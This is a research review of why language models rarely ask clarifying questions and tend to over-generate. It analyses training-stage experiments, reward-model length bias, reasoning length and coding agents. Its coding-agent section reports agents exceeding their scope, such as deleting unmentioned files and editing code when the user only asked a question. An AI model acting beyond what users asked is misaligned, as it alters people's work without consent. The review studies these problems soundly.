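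They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example dialogues and saved ten checkpoints, then applied DPO with a preference dataset called UltraFeedback and saved ten more. During SFT, agreement with the human supporters had no correlation with the amount of training. During DPO it fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. The preference data suggested a reason. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs could learn that questions tend to lose. (The count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Does that help?")

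Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation erodes this kind of behaviour. Their own figures for clarifying questions support something narrower.

| Who wrote the replies | Replies with a clarifying question | Agreement with human supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | 48 (two counsellors, separate test) |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 0.47% | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 9.8 |
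| Llama 7B, base | 3.01% | 14.5 |
| Llama 7B after SFT | 2.24% | 14.4 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 5.2 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 6.5 |

After DPO, Mistral asked roughly nine clarifying questions per thousand replies, up from five. This increase means little because it is small and the error margins overlap. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% of replies to 19.1%, and only follow-up questions became rarer. The figures show that the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the human supporters' timing less well after DPO, but not that DPO made it ask less.

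Even the fall in agreement should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers started DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. Because they chose it for its high score, that score was probably partly luck, and we should expect some decline afterwards. Luck better explains a sudden drop at the start of DPO than a steady decline over ten checkpoints, but all ten came from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently.

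They did not test the base version of Mistral, which leaves open whether SFT had already removed most of its questions. In an appendix, they tested the base model Llama 7B and versions of it that other researchers had trained on human feedback. The base model asked clarifying questions almost exactly as often as people did, though mostly at different points. SFT made the questions about a quarter less frequent but did not change how closely their timing matched people's. Preference optimisation with either DPO or PPO more than halved that agreement in timing, although PPO made the questions slightly more common again.

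The base model's human-like rate is some evidence that pretraining is not the cause. But base models are trained to continue text, and this transcript already contained a supporter who asked questions. A base model that can imitate a counsellor might still not ask a question when given only a search query.

### Preferences based only on the next reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate about why preference data would favour silent guesses. Annotators usually see a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. A direct answer looks complete at that point, while a clarifying question only helps a turn later, after the annotator has chosen. This resembles the scoring problem in single-turn tests, except that the penalty comes from the annotator's preference.

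They tested part of it with three base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. After fine-tuning each one to write clarifying questions about search queries, they sampled six candidate questions per query and used DPO to teach the model which candidates were better. The candidates stayed the same, and only the ranking method changed. One method used an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The other simulated several users with different readings of the query, had each of them answer the clarifying question, and ranked the question by how many users then got the answer they wanted.

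The researchers used F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, to score how well each model's final answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, judged on the next reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, judged on the later outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Basing preference labels on the outcome instead of the next reply raised scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points, with the same base model, candidates and algorithm. This is good evidence that the labels themselves matter. But every model in the table always asks a question before it answers, so the comparison shows that judging by the next reply is a poor way to identify useful questions, not that it teaches a model to stop asking.

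A separate test let the models choose between asking and answering. After DPO with outcome-based labels, Llama 2 asked clarifying questions on 56% of queries, up from 12% after SFT. Llama 3 went from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching version on next-reply labels, so the central part of their explanation remains untested. Llama 2 was also only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often but at random.

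Their explanation fits the shortage of questions among UltraFeedback's preferred answers. But that dataset is synthetic, so the impatience of human annotators can't be the direct cause there. A model acting as judge may have learned the same preference from people, or it may give higher scores to answers that look complete.

### How often people ask

Counting how often people ask for clarification is one way to test whether base models learned to guess from them. The emotional supporters asked in 3.05% of their turns. In two other sets of conversations that Shaikh and colleagues examined, English teachers asked in 3.77% and people soliciting donations in 0.28%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the replies instead, the rates were 0% for emotional support, 0.57% for teaching and 0% for soliciting donations. People's rates are low partly because most turns need no clarification, but they are still higher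 than GPT-3.5's.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* identifies which turns were ambiguous in 100 dialogues from a building game in Minecraft, which we need to know to judge whether people ask when they should. The human builders asked 182 clarification questions, mostly about the task, such as which colour to use or which way a row should run. The researchers also identified 40 ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the other side", and found only one with a related question nearby.

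Many of those ambiguities were harmless. If the instructor says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers. Instead of asking first, builders could also place the blocks and then say "like that?", which works when blocks are easy to move and the other person is watching. Models could learn to guess from dialogues like these without learning to check afterward.

Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, DeepSeek-R1 8B on three, and the human builders on none. But the models' prompt required them to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, and the human builders had no such rule, so the prompt may explain why the models asked more often.

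### Base and instruction-tuned models on ambiguous sentences

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen models translate each ambiguous Chinese sentence into English 50 times, then grouped the translations by meaning. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced the first reading 40% of the time and the second 42%, and the rest were other or poor translations. The instruction-tuned version produced the first every time. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave the second reading 86% of the time and the first 4%, and tuning raised the second to 100%.

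The same thing happened across the dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced the entropy of the meanings (a measure of how widely they spread) from 1.53 to 0.42. Mo and colleagues report that tuning also shrank the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, from 0.30 to 0.06 in this model. They conclude that tuning makes models overconfident about ambiguous text.

The effect has less to do with ambiguity than that comparison suggests. Tuning also reduced the spread of translations for unambiguous sentences, from 1.31 to 0.38. Qwen2.5-7B's translations were 23% more spread out for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones before tuning, and 16% more afterwards. In the other four pairs of models, the percentage was higher after tuning. So tuning seems to reduce variety in general, and the tuned models still respond somewhat differently to ambiguous sentences. Some of the base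 models' variety was probably just loose translation, since their average quality scores were lower.

The study also measures which readings models produce, not whether they ask for clarification. The task requires one English sentence, so a model has no chance to ask. A base model that alternates between two readings still picks one silently each time, and someone who requests a single translation can't see the other 49. The base models also strongly preferred some readings. Given a sentence that could mean either "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak that protect it", models tended to choose the first, which is much more common in ordinary writing.

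These results suggest that pretraining and instruction tuning both contribute. A pretrained model has learned which reading people usually intend, and it already gives single, unqualified answers. Instruction tuning makes the model answer according to that reading nearly every time, so a user who meant the less common one is less likely to get it. Neither the pretrained nor the tuned model indicates that another reading exists.

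### Following models through every stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of questions that a model shouldn't simply answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog owner gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to use, without stating the dog's weight. A model gets credit for declining, asking for the missing detail, pointing out the problem or answering each possible reading. Another model grades the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

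The researchers used Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 with a public checkpoint after each training stage. SFT and DPO generally improved abstention (the benchmark's term for withholding a plain answer) compared with the base model. The main exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, where abstention dropped sharply during SFT. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention compared with the DPO checkpoint.

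That puts the decline earlier than an explanation based on preference judges would. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained too few examples with missing details. If nearly every training question includes everything needed to answer it, a model can learn that questions are always answerable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests a similar gap in preference data. In four of the open preference datasets it examined, including UltraFeedback and the one used for Tülu, more than 75% of prompts were rated "good" or "excellent". High-performing datasets mostly contained precise prompts. Vague requests are probably rare in such data, though the ratings do not measure that directly.

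The improvements in Tülu's other categories are harder to interpret. Its post-training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the datasets in the benchmark, which contains similar questions. This overlap could inflate the gains, but it does not explain the drop on missing details.

More recent comparisons on open models find that confidence increases stage by stage, although they measure related habits rather than clarifying questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) put 22,267 questions to Mistral and Llama models after each stage and counted high-confidence wrong answers. The increase began in SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of such errors by up to 13.7. In the random-draw test by Jang and colleagues, OLMo 2's error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. If probability keeps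 concentrating on a model's most likely reply, a clarifying question such as "Which version?" will become less likely whenever it isn't that reply.

### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects of their extra training. When a question left out necessary information, some of the models invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

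Both models learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, so their results show the effect of imitation, not of reinforcement learning. The decline in Tülu's last stage is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in training favours definite replies, which fits the theoretical argument about right-or-wrong marking.

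Some of the failure depends on how people run the model as well as on how developers trained it. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, without changing its weights, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Reasoning doesn't always discourage questions. In the Minecraft experiment, adding "Think step by step" to the instructions for Llama 2 13B raised the number of questions it asked from 276 to 303, and a worked example raised it to 327. The prompt required the model to ask about unclear instructions, and reasoning may have helped it follow that rule. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which scores models on whether they ask at the right times and counts extra turns against them, ranked the reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Pro first. GPT 4.1, which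 has no reasoning mode, was close behind. Another reasoning model, K2-Think V2, lost marks for asking too much.

Reinforcement learning can also improve abstention if the reward is different. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for recognising unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, and the model improved at both. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for efficient reasoning also improved abstention. Given these results, the decline in Tülu is better explained by what its reward counted as success, or by its training tasks, than by reinforcement learning itself.

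### What a comparison of checkpoints leaves mixed together

When developers take a model from SFT to DPO, they change the training prompts, the loss function, the total amount of training, and possibly the models that generate the answers. A difference between the two checkpoints shows the combined effect of these changes. The sequence of stages that *The Alignment Paradox* calls a "causal ladder" therefore can't show whether the same algorithm would have produced the same confidence with another preference dataset.

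Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and change the data suggest that data matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues' outcome-based labels are the clearest example. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that failed completely on ambiguous queries did well after SFT on clarification data, so imitation can teach models to ask as readily as to guess. SFT also need not make answers less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) set up its SFT examples differently and kept the base model's range of meanings while matching the quality of ordinary tuning.

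The opposite experiment changes the algorithm and keeps the starting point fixed. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of one checkpoint with SFT, DPO or GRPO. They measured whether each version followed evidence in the prompt when it conflicted with what the model had memorised. DPO brought this behaviour close to its maximum on prompts like those in training, SFT improved it moderately, and GRPO hardly changed it. They also found that SFT and DPO largely strengthened mechanisms already present in the starting model. A similar experiment on clarifying questions would be useful, although it couldn't completely separate the effects of data and algorithm, because SFT trains on single answers and DPO on pairs of answers, so the two can't use exactly the same examples.

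Earlier training can also alter the effect of a later stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical SFT, the copies behaved almost alike. After identical DPO, the tendency to refuse harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained last on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained last on safety material. Someone who compared checkpoints from only one copy would attribute the whole loss to DPO and miss the effect of pretraining. The effect almost disappeared when those last tokens were a tiny fraction of all pretraining, and the experiment measured refusals, not clarifying questions, so the effect on whether a large model asks questions may be small.

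Comparisons that start from a base model have a further problem, because base models often don't answer a direct question sensibly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) first gives its base models three example exchanges. It uses versions with and without formatting such as lists, in case the formatting affects the replies. Examples that contain no clarifying questions could likewise teach a base model to guess. If so, a change between the base and SFT models might come partly from removing the examples.

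Agreement between several open models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share almost the same post-training recipe, and that the preference data for the four model families it studies come from only two lineages. If both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 become less likely to ask, the two results may not be independent.

Leading commercial models may also go through training that open models do not. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models to see whether ending a question with "right?" made them more likely to agree. Recent frontier models resisted this pressure, but no checkpoint from any stage of four open pipelines did. This is consistent with frontier developers using an extra training step, though the step can't be identified from the open checkpoints. If those developers have added something similar for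 ambiguous requests, studies of Tülu and OLMo will miss it.

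## Experiments on training: why models write more than is needed

Length is easier to study than clarifying questions because researchers can count tokens without judging the purpose of each reply. But excess length can be padding in chat answers, long reasoning before an answer, or unrequested changes by coding agents, and these may have different causes. The most detailed experiments are about chat answers and focus on the reward model.

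### How much of the reward was length

By 2023, researchers knew that RLHF tended to make answers longer, but most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer answers. They trained SFT versions of Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model was told to write better and worse replies, so no human judged them.

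PPO raised both the reward and the length in all three. To separate the two, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Any improvement within a bin had to come from something other than length.

They also ran PPO with a formula in place of the learned reward model. The formula scored answers only on length, giving the most points to those of a chosen length. Simulated annotators (OpenAI models prompted to pick the better of two answers) then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from.

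| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because the answers before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, which left few bins to compare. In a second run that was more strongly constrained to stay close to the SFT model, the share was still small, at 15%. Stack is the exception, perhaps because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit and PPO could not lengthen them much.

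The length-only reward came within two percentage points of the learned one every time. The simulated annotators may prefer long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length while staying close to the SFT model apparently made answers fuller as well as longer, so some of the extra text was probably useful. The result still reflects poorly on the learned reward models, since a formula that did not measure content did about as well.

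### The reward model and the data behind it

Singhal and colleagues then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the resulting answers. A dash means they report no usable result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger pull towards the SFT model | 120 | 250 | 97 |
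| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long answers left out of the updates | 127 | – | – |
| Penalty for length | – | – | 72 |
| Reward model trained on length-balanced pairs | – | 148 | 82 |
| Reward model trained with extra mismatched pairs | 139 | 256 | 112 |

Only one change made answers shorter than the SFT model's. For Stack, the researchers removed preference pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. After PPO with a reward model trained on the remaining pairs, answers averaged 148 tokens, and simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. Changes to PPO itself often shortened answers, but length still accounted for a similar share of any gain in reward. This is why Singhal and colleagues blame the reward model more than PPO.

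The preference for longer answers in the training data seems too slight to explain the length bias on its own. Always choosing the longer answer would match the preferences 56% of the time in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72. To find out why, the researchers tracked individual pairs through the reward model's training. The model never became confident about most pairs. Where it did, the longer answer had usually won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The reward model relied on length because that was the easiest pattern to learn.

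Balancing the data therefore doesn't always work. For RLCD, it only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. For WebGPT, it removed the correlation but left the reward model's accuracy at 52.6%, barely above chance. Another method adds mismatched pairs, in which a poor answer to the right question is ranked above a good answer to a different question, so the reward model has to take relevance into account. This halved the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 and slightly improved accuracy.

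Blaming the reward model for the extra length is reasonable, but it understates PPO's role. Tripling the penalty for diverging from the SFT model cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120 with the same reward model, as expected from RLHF theory. All of this evidence comes from one small model from early 2023.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their reward models, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (around 170 to 180 words), and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

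None of the five models passed. An older one built on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose correctly once that answer was padded. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, gave correct answers lower scores for being long.

The researchers then reduced the bias by changing the reward models' internal activations. They averaged each model's activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. Subtracting that component from every activation narrowed the gaps in both the old and the new models. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy over the five models fell only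 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because changing the representation of length changed the scores. Fein and colleagues used the corrected rewards only to choose the best of 64 ready-made answers, where accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a chat model with them.

The older bias towards length also persists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists high scores for long answers, extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks among the faults it aims to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from real human votes in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer lost. A reward model that prefers the longer answer in these cases has overgeneralised, since it can't be copying the voters.

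### What a length penalty can break

The obvious fix is to penalize length, as Park and colleagues did in DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* tried this in reinforcement learning, training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and one of the newer reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

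With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* concludes that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because hedges use tokens and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues had found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

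The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The reward model was also among those that had already overcorrected for length in the mathematics test, so the penalty may have been correcting a bias that no longer existed. Even so, the result suggests that using a length penalty to reduce over-generation could make silent ambiguity resolution worse, because the penalty discourages phrases such as "if you mean the 1982 film".

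Short answers can have other faults too. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Developers could easily miss such side effects. The paper reviews 30 published corrections for biases in preference training, and none was published with enough results to show that it removed a bias without creating another. The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show this. The same corrected reward model can succeed or fail depending on which model a developer trains with it, so the developer has to train that model (or at least select from its answers) and measure what else changed.

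### Learning when to stop from examples

Models learn how long an answer should be during SFT, before any reward model is involved. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why the chat models of the time rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000. They fine-tuned the base model GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same SFT data, removing answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. When asked for long articles, the resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

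The 1,000-word version kept 98% of the data and the 2,000-word version 99.9%, so fewer than one example in fifty doubled the length the model could reach. Adding 6,000 examples of between 2,000 and 32,000 words raised it beyond 10,000. The base model had read much longer documents in pretraining, but that didn't help until SFT included long answers. (Removing everything over 500 words also removes whole kinds of task, so the first comparison is less clean than the second.)

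This shortage of long examples seems to have been common. According to *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), answers over 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of chat SFT data. *WritingBench* (2025) still found that most models stopped at around 3,000 tokens.

These experiments are about answers that are too short, but they are relevant to over-generation because they show that a model learns where to stop from its SFT examples. If those examples end with a summary and an offer of further help, the model should learn to end its answers the same way.

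It is harder to say how badly base models fail to stop. A base model has learned where web pages and books end, which is no guide to when a question has been answered, so we should expect it to run on. But the studies of excess length described here tested chat models, and base models would be hard to measure fairly because they would probably copy the length of any example exchanges in the prompt. Pretraining may well leave models without a clear stopping point, but nobody seems to have measured how much of today's padding comes from pretraining.

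### Padding in recent chat models

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured padding with 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest adequate reply, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?", and counted how many characters each of 76 models produced beyond that length. Some prompts asked for a fact and others for one line of code. A third group was too unclear to answer, such as "fix this" or a bare "42", and for most of these the ideal reply was a short clarifying question. The table shows the median excess for some well-known models, all from 2025 or earlier.

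| Model | Unclear input | Fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234 | 303 | 741 | 426 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models, was the most concise. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so a model's age accounts for about 4% of the variation in wordiness. How much a model pads its answers also depends on the type of request. GPT-5 added less to factual answers than any other model but wrote 273 unneeded characters when the request was unclear.

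Over-generation and silent ambiguity resolution can occur together when the input is unclear. When the whole prompt was "1", DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning included the option of asking for clarification, but the model instead answered on the assumption that the user wanted information about the number one. A character count can't distinguish such a guess from a long, polite clarifying question, so the high figures for unclear input don't all represent guesses.

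Borisov and colleagues suspect that post-training causes over-generation, since capable models can clearly be brief. Their measurements fit this but can't confirm it, because the models also differ in pretraining. The researchers sent no system prompt and set the temperature to 0 where they could, so most of the differences between models probably come from the weights. This isn't certain, because Olmo 3.1's written reasoning refers to instructions in a system prompt, which either the hosting company added or the model hallucinated.

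### Writing more when unsure

A rival explanation is that models pad their answers when they don't know the answer, much as people do. Zhang, Das and Zhang call this verbosity compensation in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024). They gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time and Llama 3 70B 14%. Some verbose replies repeated the question, some listed several possible answers, and others were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the size of a dataset.

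Verbose replies also contained less of the correct answer than concise ones, by 12 percentage points on average, even though the scoring didn't penalise extra words. In the four models examined for uncertainty, longer replies came with more uncertainty. The researchers suggest that this link begins with the first token. An informative token, such as the first digit of a number, stands out only when the model is sure. Otherwise the model picks a safe token, perhaps the start of a restated question. Stopping there would leave the sentence unfinished, so the model continues and the reply grows longer.

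This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Hard questions could make a model both uncertain and wordy without one causing the other. Researchers could test the mechanism by making the same question easier, for instance by moving the relevant passage to the top of the document, and checking whether the reply gets shorter.

Uncertainty also can't explain most of the padding that Borisov and colleagues found. DeepSeek V3.2 surely knows who discovered penicillin, yet it answered with several paragraphs on the history of the drug. The two studies probably measured different behaviors. One is a general preference for full answers, which models can learn from reward models and SFT examples. The other appears when a model has been told to be brief and doesn't know what to write. Training could matter there too, since a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" could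 give that short answer instead.

### Long reasoning before an answer

Reasoning models produce far more text than chat models, but users never see much of it, and long reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a padded answer. In Borisov and colleagues' test, turning on reasoning changed Claude Opus 4.5's average excess from 97 characters to 99. It halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus.

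How much of the reasoning is unnecessary depends on how "unnecessary" is defined. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the first step at which a model, if stopped and asked, would give its eventual answer. In five models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning came after that step. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) used a different reference point and found that, on average across six models, 64% of about 8,300 tokens were unnecessary. Both figures rely on hindsight. When a model first reaches its final answer, that answer hasn't yet been checked, and some of the later text checks it, so not all of that text is wasted.

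In other results, the extra thinking is harder to justify as checking. When *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 models thought for about 42 more tokens per added option. The models also thought longer about questions with numerical answers, even simple ones, which the paper tentatively attributes to the large share of mathematics in post-training. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that on easy mathematics, thinking helped mainly models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models could often have skipped it.

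Ambiguity also lengthens reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that notice early that a question lacks a necessary premise and then speculate at length about what the user meant. It also reports that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones. This could be because uncertainty makes models write more, or because of GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers. Measurements on finished models can't separate the two explanations, so the Dr. GRPO experiments remain the better evidence that training matters here.

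### Extra work by coding agents

Coding agents can over-generate by changing more code than a task needs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful code changes by 18 recent models. On a standard set of Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who fixed the same problem. However, 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. When test files were excluded, the ratio was 1.09.

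To find unnecessary code, the researchers undid each block of a change separately, reran the project's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. The agents did worse than the developers on a second check, which also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix. But that check was bound to favour developers because it uses their work as the standard.

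Agents added 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks of code while writing the fix itself, and only 4% (154) while exploring or debugging. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend changing training, for example by deleting unneeded blocks from the example solutions that models imitate, though they haven't tested this. Their comparison of models supports the recommendation better than the timing does. With the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Much of that difference must come from the models' weights, though the comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

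Some agents also act when the user only wanted an answer. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one as the user, asking only questions such as "why is this slow?". Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions to change something about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Its developer, Moonshot, has acknowledged "excessive proactiveness" and speculates that training on long tasks caused it. That is plausible, since an agent that stops to ask may never finish a long task in training, but Lim and Neo did not test it.

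How often a coding agent does more than it was asked can depend as much on the software around the model as on the weights. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted actions outside the scope of a harmless request, such as deleting a file the user never mentioned. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took such actions in 1.1% of runs with one agent program and 27.7% with another. Within a single program, switching models changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

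Review meant as a safeguard can also add unwanted work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which AI reviewers challenge a coding agent's plan. On one task, the agent working alone produced a correct 24-line change. When the agent worked with reviewers, one asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The agent added code for that case and removed a setting that other code relied on, and the resulting 32-line change failed the tests.

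## Experiments that change the conversation and keep the model fixed

Experiments on training change the weights and keep the conversation the same. Researchers can also give one finished model the same task in two different conversations.

### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and Hayashi built their conversations from existing test questions. One is a school mathematics problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers split it into five pieces. The first gives only the goal ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"), and the others add his opponent, his speed, the target and the melting.

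They split 600 instructions this way, covering six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. Each model attempted every instruction under three conditions. In the full condition, it received the original wording in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. In the turn-by-turn condition, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Nobody told the tested model that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces.

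The experiment tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten attempts per instruction in each condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1's average scores, out of 100, are typical of the stronger models.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
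| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Over all models and tasks, models averaged 95.1% of their full score when the pieces were concatenated, but scored 39% lower than their full score when the pieces came turn by turn. In the turn-by-turn condition, stronger models lost about as large a share as weaker ones, and every model kept between 50% and 66% of its full score.

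The concatenated condition contains the same reworded pieces, so scores would have dropped there too if the splitting had lost information. The 95.1% is partly due to selection, since the researchers discarded any instruction that lost more than a fifth of its score when they joined the pieces back together. But selection can't explain why the remaining instructions became so much harder when the pieces arrived one at a time.

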